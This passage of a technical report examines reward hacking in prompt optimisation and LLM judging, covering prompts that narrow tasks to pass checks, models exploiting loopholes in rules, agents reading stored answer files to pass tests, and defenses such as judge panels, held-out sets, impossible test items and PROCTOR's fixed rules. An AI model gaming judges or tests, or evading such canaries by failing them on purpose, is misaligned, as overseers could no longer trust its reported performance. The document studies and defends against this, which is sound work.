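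All these incidents come from one author's system, which uses a single family of models and which he can't release. They show that such failures happen, but not how often. Optimisation didn't always go wrong. In the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases, although the held-out gain was only two more passes.

### Prompts that narrow the task

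*PrefPO* tried to measure how often optimised prompts game their criteria, which it calls prompt hacking. It used 148 requests with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of sentences, and optimised the wording of each request separately. TextGrad turned one request for at least 50 sentences into a demand for exactly 65. Other rewrites banned words the user had never mentioned. Such changes can make the check easier to pass, but they also restrict the writer in ways the user didn't ask for.

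GPT-4.1 voted three times on whether each prompt was a hack, and the majority decided.

| | Prompts flagged as hacks | Requests passed in all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 12.8% | – |
| TextGrad | 85.8% | 84.5% |
| *PrefPO* | 37.2% | 82.4% |
| *PrefPO*, told to make minimal changes | 31% | 75.7% |

No human checked the flags, but the 12.8% on the original prompts are presumably false alarms, because nobody had optimised those prompts. If GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged honest rewrites at the same rate and caught every real hack, the true rates would be about 84% for TextGrad and 28% for *PrefPO*. But the false-alarm rate may be higher for long prompts, and TextGrad's were on average 14.7 times as long as the originals, compared with 4.7 times for *PrefPO*.

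*PrefPO* suggests that its method hacks less than TextGrad because picking the better of two outputs is easier than grading one, and because the method revises only the losing prompt. TextGrad differs in both respects, so the comparison can't show which difference matters.

The experiment left out GEPA and MIPROv2, which search for one prompt to use across many requests. An instruction to write exactly 65 sentences can work for one request but would spoil most others, so a search over shared prompts would probably drop it. It wouldn't drop an instruction for this reason if the instruction raises the judge's score on almost every request, as citing section numbers might.

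### Loopholes in rules

The 25-fold advantage for reinforcement learning that Wahi cites comes from Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They tested whether models find loopholes in regulations when told only to get a high score. They took 32 real sets of rules and removed amendments that had closed known loopholes. They also invented 20 sets with planted loopholes, set in fictional worlds. The model Qwen3-30B-A3B read the rules and proposed a plan, and a simulation run by Gemini 3 Flash scored the result. Whenever a plan succeeded through a loophole, the simulation added a rule to close it.

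One experiment compared reinforcement learning with three methods that didn't change the model's weights and used the same number of rollouts. Best-of-n sampled all its plans at once, without seeing the new rules. Repeated prompting showed the model each new rule, and EvoPrompt combined and mutated earlier attempts.

| Share of known loopholes found | Real rules | Invented rules | Fictional worlds |
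|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 53.8% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| Repeated prompting | 42.8% | 46.5% | 50.9% |
| EvoPrompt | 53.4% | 52.4% | 59.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 52.0% | 52.1% |

Reinforcement learning found the most loopholes in the real rules, by less than 8 points, but best-of-n and EvoPrompt did better in the fictional worlds. Liu and colleagues think reinforcement learning did well on the real rules because those rules contain several interacting weaknesses, so there is more to find after each one is closed. None of the other methods rewrites a reusable prompt from written criticism, as GEPA does, so the experiment doesn't show how GEPA would compare.

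These plans mostly seem to exploit the rules rather than the simulation that scores them. When Liu and colleagues showed the model two plans, it couldn't reliably predict which one the simulation would score higher. A company's rubric can have similar loopholes, and a judge that applies the rubric faithfully will reward outputs that exploit them.

Liu and colleagues also asked the model to review the loopholes it had found during reinforcement learning. It flagged only 37% of them as exploitative, so a company that uses the same model as both assistant and judge could miss most loopholes of this kind.

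## Keeping a judge reliable during prompt search

A model that flags only 37% of its own loopholes is a poor safeguard, so the support company needs other ways to tell whether a higher score means better replies. It can collect evidence that the search didn't use, combine several judges, search less aggressively, add checks that don't depend on a judge, or repair the judge. Researchers have tested most of these remedies on fine-tuning or best-of-n, but few on prompt search.

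### New requests and a new judge

Testing a prompt on new requests can expose an answer copied from the training set, such as a 14-day refund deadline that is right only for monthly plans. It won't expose the pointless citations if the same judge does the grading. A different judge might mark the citations down even on the training requests, but it wouldn't catch the deadline error there because 14 days is the correct answer to those requests. Finding both faults takes new requests and a new judge, and Wahi recommends that a test protocol state whether it uses one or both.

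A new judge can also be wrong. When Lumer and colleagues compared judges with a human grader, Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with the human on the relevance of sources 91.1% of the time, against 77.8% for the original judge. But it did no better than the original judge's 80% on whether a source supported the claim, which mattered more for the agent's score. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) compared two learned judges from different model families. The judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the judges tended to prefer opposite answers. A company whose judges disagree this much needs human grades to know which to trust.

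If the company keeps using a held-out set to make decisions, the winner's curse inflates the held-out score too. If staff test 20 prompts on the same 500 held-out requests, and every prompt really solves 70% of such requests, the best will score about 74% on average. With 100 requests, it will score about 79%. Using the held-out score to decide when to stop has a similar effect. Wahi therefore recommends keeping a final set that nobody uses during development.

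The rejection rule in *MAS-PromptBench* (2026), which tests optimisers on multi-agent systems, doesn't have this protection. It keeps the original prompts unless the optimised ones score higher on the validation tasks, but the search already used those scores to choose the optimised prompts. If 20 new prompts and the original are equally good and all 21 scores vary independently, the best new prompt will still beat the original 20 times out of 21.

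### Several judges

If judges make different mistakes, averaging their grades should cancel some of them. Suppose k judges grade the same reply, each judge's error has variance σ², and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

(kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²) / k² = σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

| Error variance of the average | 1 judge | 5 judges | 100 judges |
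|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors (ρ = 0) | σ² | 0.20σ² | 0.01σ² |
| ρ = 0.4 | σ² | 0.52σ² | 0.41σ² |
| ρ = 0.6 | σ² | 0.68σ² | 0.60σ² |

Averaging five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 reduces the standard deviation of the error by only 18%, and adding more judges hardly helps. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item.

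Asking the same judge several times doesn't remove its preferences. When Lumer and colleagues tried repeated scoring, it made the results of the two searches more alike, but it didn't improve the held-out gain and tripled the number of judge calls.

Afrin and Shihab prove that the company can't detect a mistake all its judges share by looking for replies on which the judges disagree. If all five judges add a point whenever a reply cites a section, their grades look exactly as they would if citations really made replies a point better. The company needs evidence from outside the panel, such as human grades, to tell the two cases apart.

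Earlier work on reward models also found shared mistakes of this kind. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five T5 models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times to produce 25 reward models. These were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two with different pretraining were each used to pick the best of 16 answers, their top choices differed more than half the time.

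Averaging five reward models with different pretraining protected better against overoptimisation than averaging five with the same pretraining, and both worked better than a single model. Neither ensemble removed the errors that all its members shared. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, models trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats.

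For a company that uses prompted judges, the closest equivalent is probably a panel of models from different developers instead of one model with five rubrics. Wahi treats it as an open question how reliable such a panel would stay during a prompt search, where an optimiser can learn what all the models score highly.

### Five judges in a search

Afrin and Shihab also calculated how much a search can lose to judging errors. If a system returns the answer with the highest average grade out of K, and the errors are normally distributed with variance v, the expected loss in true quality compared with the best of the K answers is at most

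2 · √(2 · v · ln K)

Going from one judge to five whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 lowers this limit by 18%, while going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises it by 73%. A longer search can therefore outweigh the benefit of a larger panel. The limit also assumes that the judges' errors don't get worse as the search adapts to earlier grades, which is likely to be false if the prompt optimiser reads the judges' criticism.

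One experiment tested five learned judges on school mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. A very small model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and each method picked one answer per problem.

| How the system picked from 32 answers | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 7.5% |
| Plain average of five judges | 10.0% |
| Lowest of the five grades | 10.8% |
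| Average with a penalty for disagreement | 10.8% |
| Weights that allow for correlated errors | 10.8% |
| Weights from CARE, a model of shared causes of error | 9.2% |
| A perfect judge | 36.7% |

A single answer from this model is right about 3% of the time, so the judges helped, but they missed most of the available correct answers. The difference between 10.0% and 10.8% is one problem, and no method was reliably better than the plain average. Averaged over every possible panel, selecting answers with five judges solved 2.8 percentage points more problems than selecting with one (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). Five judges also overstated the quality of the chosen answer less than one judge did.

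The company could therefore start with a plain average and put its effort into finding judges that make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab also derived a guarantee that a company could in principle compute from its own data, but with 80 problems it was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful guarantee would require about 100,000 pairs of answers.

### Searching less hard

Best-of-n always returns the answer with the highest grade from the judge. Soft best-of-n picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ · grade), so a higher λ favours high grades more strongly. Suppose four answers have grades of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. At λ = 5, the system returns them 56%, 34%, 8% and 2% of the time. At λ = 0 it ignores the grades, and at a very high λ it works like ordinary best-of-n.

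HedgeTune, the method that Khalaf and colleagues propose for choosing n or λ, starts from a sample of answers with both the judge's score and the true reward. It converts each judge's score to a percentile u between 0 and 1, which gives an estimate r(u) of the true reward at each percentile. Best-of-n returns percentile u with density n · uⁿ⁻¹, so its average true reward is the integral of r(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹. At the best n, a small change in n no longer changes this average, so its derivative is zero:

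∫₀¹ r(u) · (1 + n · ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

HedgeTune solves this equation numerically and rounds n to a whole number. For soft best-of-n, it looks for the λ at which the judge's percentile and the true reward have zero covariance among the answers the system returns. While the covariance is positive, stricter selection still helps.

Suppose the only correct replies are those the judge scores between its 80th and 95th percentiles. Best-of-n then returns a correct reply with probability 0.95ⁿ − 0.8ⁿ, which is 15% for one draw, 50% for nine and 8% for fifty. The equation gives n ≈ 8.6, so HedgeTune would set n to nine.

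The company needs true rewards to estimate r(u), and the judge can't supply them. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a stronger judge could provide them, but HedgeTune would then miss any mistakes the two judges share. Human grades are safer, but a random sample of 500 replies contains only about 25 from the judge's top 5%, and best-of-50 nearly always returns an answer from that range. The company would do better to have people grade extra replies from the top of the judge's ranking.

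Khalaf and colleagues tested HedgeTune only on choosing among answers from a fixed distribution. A new prompt changes the answers and therefore r(u), so the company would have to calibrate again for each prompt. The company can use the method to set how many drafts the support assistant writes for each customer, but not to decide how long to search for a prompt.

Wahi's prompt-optimisation system, PROCTOR, stops after three consecutive rounds without a higher training score. In his later paper, he warns that a plateau in the search's own score is a poor signal to stop, because the true reward may already have been falling for some time. It makes more sense to stop when an independent judge or human graders no longer see an improvement, but for prompt search this is still only a proposal.

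PROCTOR also limits each round to two edits and one new example. Over many rounds, these small changes can still add up to a long list of memorised cases, so the company should also track their total number.

### Checks that a judge can't overrule

Wahi designed PROCTOR in response to the incidents described earlier. One model diagnoses failures, another proposes a change to the prompt, and a third reviews the change. None of the three has tools or sees the held-out tasks. A coordinating agent runs the tests, and only it can edit the prompt.

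Before the reviewer sees a change, the coordinator checks it against fixed rules. It rejects any change that exceeds the limits on edits and examples, tells the agent to read files or run commands, or breaks the required output format. The reviewer can't reverse these rejections. If a change passes the rules and the reviewer approves it, the coordinator applies it and reruns the training tasks. If the pass rate drops and the coordinator can't repair the drop, it undoes the change.

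Wahi logged 13 rejections and reversals in about 50 rounds.

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the change | 6 |
| The change told the agent to use tools | 3 |
| The change added too many examples | 2 |
| The change replaced a rubric with a placeholder | 1 |
| An agent passed an impossible test item | 1 |

The six changes that lowered the pass rate had all passed the fixed rules and the reviewer. One of them cut it from 88.9% to 33.3%, so changes need to be tested even after they have been reviewed. The two rejections for too many examples happened partly because the instructions allowed three examples per round while the rule allowed only one. Wahi also writes that a person caught the placeholder, so the automatic checks didn't catch all 13. He doesn't report a comparison with the same searches run without the checks, so their overall benefit is unmeasured.

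Checking the prompt's text before running the tests uses very few tokens compared with running them. In one search with 100 test cases, diagnosing failures, writing the change and reviewing it took about 15,000 tokens, while running the tests took about 45 million.

The reviewer still has to judge things that fixed rules can't. For example, a new instruction might include a refund deadline that came from the published policy, or one that the optimiser inferred from three failed requests. The wording could be identical, but only the policy justifies keeping it. PROCTOR's reviewer also looks for runs of about ten words copied from a training case, which an ordinary program could do more reliably. After a rejection, the optimiser gets up to three attempts and retains the reviewer's objections, so it may learn to satisfy the reviewer without improving the prompt.

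An impossible item is a test question whose stored answer is deliberately wrong. The company could store "53 days" as the answer to a question about the refund deadline, when no policy mentions 53 days. An assistant that replies "53 days" has probably had access to the stored answers. Wahi got the idea from a faulty test that accidentally required agents to report an ordinary full stop as a contract violation. The agents that had read the answer files passed it, which showed that their perfect scores were false.

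A program should check for the exact wrong answer, because a lenient judge could pass an honest reply and cause a false alarm. The company should keep these items out of the average score and out of the training set, where the optimiser could copy "53 days" into the prompt. Impossible items can reveal leaked answers but not a judge's bias towards section numbers. The evidence that they work is one accidental success, and Wahi notes that an agent could evade them by failing them on purpose.

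### Repairing the judge

Once the company knows what its judge gets wrong, it can rewrite the rubric. But trying several rubrics on a few graded replies and keeping the best is also a search and can overfit in the same way. Wahi's code judge agreed with the reference ratings far more often on the 15 directories used for tuning than on the full set.

The judge gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a service that would eventually run out of memory, while an engineer had given it 1. It also praised a library's error handling as defensive, although the code silently discarded every error. Two of the rewrites capped the grade for code with particular kinds of memory leak, but neither raised overall agreement above its starting level. A rule written for one fault helps only where that fault occurs, and it can disturb other grades.

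The company can reduce this risk by collecting two sets of human-graded replies, using one to revise the rubric and the other to test the revised rubric once. Both sets should include replies written with the latest optimised prompt, because earlier replies rarely cite sections. The company should also keep the judge unchanged during each search.

Wahi proposes a larger change that divides the judge's work among four models. One lists the facts without grading, one argues for a high grade, one argues for a low grade, and one decides the grade. Any serious fault the deciding model confirms would cap the grade. He hasn't tested this design, and he warns that debate between models can make them more confident without making them more accurate.

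### A protocol for the support assistant

Suppose the company has 800 past requests for its next search. Lumer and colleagues kept all questions about the same article in one set, and the company can likewise keep together requests that are nearly identical or concern the same incident. Splitting by broad subject would go too far, because the assistant is supposed to learn the refund rules.

| Set | Requests | What the company logs | What it decides |
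|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 50 | The judge's grades and reasons | How to rewrite the prompt |
| Validation | 100 | The judge's average grade | Which prompts the search keeps |
| Monitoring | 150 | Grades from another developer's model, rule checks, reply length, share of replies citing a section | When to stop, and which prompt to test |
| Final | 500 | All these scores for the old and new prompts, and human grades for 200 requests | Whether to adopt the new prompt |

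The optimiser has access only to the training requests and the validation scores. For every version of the prompt, the company records the full text, its length, the number of examples, any passages copied from training requests, and the version of the judge. It adds five impossible items to the final set and scores them separately.

The company sets a budget of 3,000 rollouts in advance and runs the monitoring set each time the search finds a new best prompt. It stops the search early if the grades from the other developer's model fail to improve on three monitoring runs in a row. It then runs the final test on the prompt with the best monitoring grade.

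For 200 of the final requests, staff see the old and new replies in random order, without knowing which prompt produced which, and mark whether each one solves the customer's problem. The company keeps the old prompt if any of the following is true:

- The assistant gives the stored answer to an impossible item, and nobody can find a harmless explanation.
- The new prompt breaks more of the fixed rules, such as required links or the maximum length.
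- The new prompt produces more serious errors, such as promising a refund that the policy forbids.
- The 95% confidence interval for the improvement in human grades includes zero or lies below it.

Suppose that on 18% of the 200 requests the new prompt succeeds where the old one failed, and on 8% it fails where the old one succeeded. The gain is 10 points, with a margin of about 7, so the new prompt passes the last test. If the figures are 15% and 10%, the gain is only 5 points and the company keeps the old prompt, even though the new one may be better. Grading all 500 requests would reduce the margin to about 4 points. The company has to choose the number beforehand, because grading more replies only after a disappointing result gives the new prompt a second chance to pass by luck.

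Now suppose the search judge's average rises from 7.0 to 8.2 on the final set, while the other developer's model gives both prompts 7.1. Human graders find that the share of solved requests rose from 60% to 61%, and the share of replies citing a section rose from 3% to 90%. The company rejects the prompt. It can delete the citation instruction and try again, but because it used the final set to decide what to change, the revised prompt needs a final test on new requests. The old final set can become validation data for the next search.
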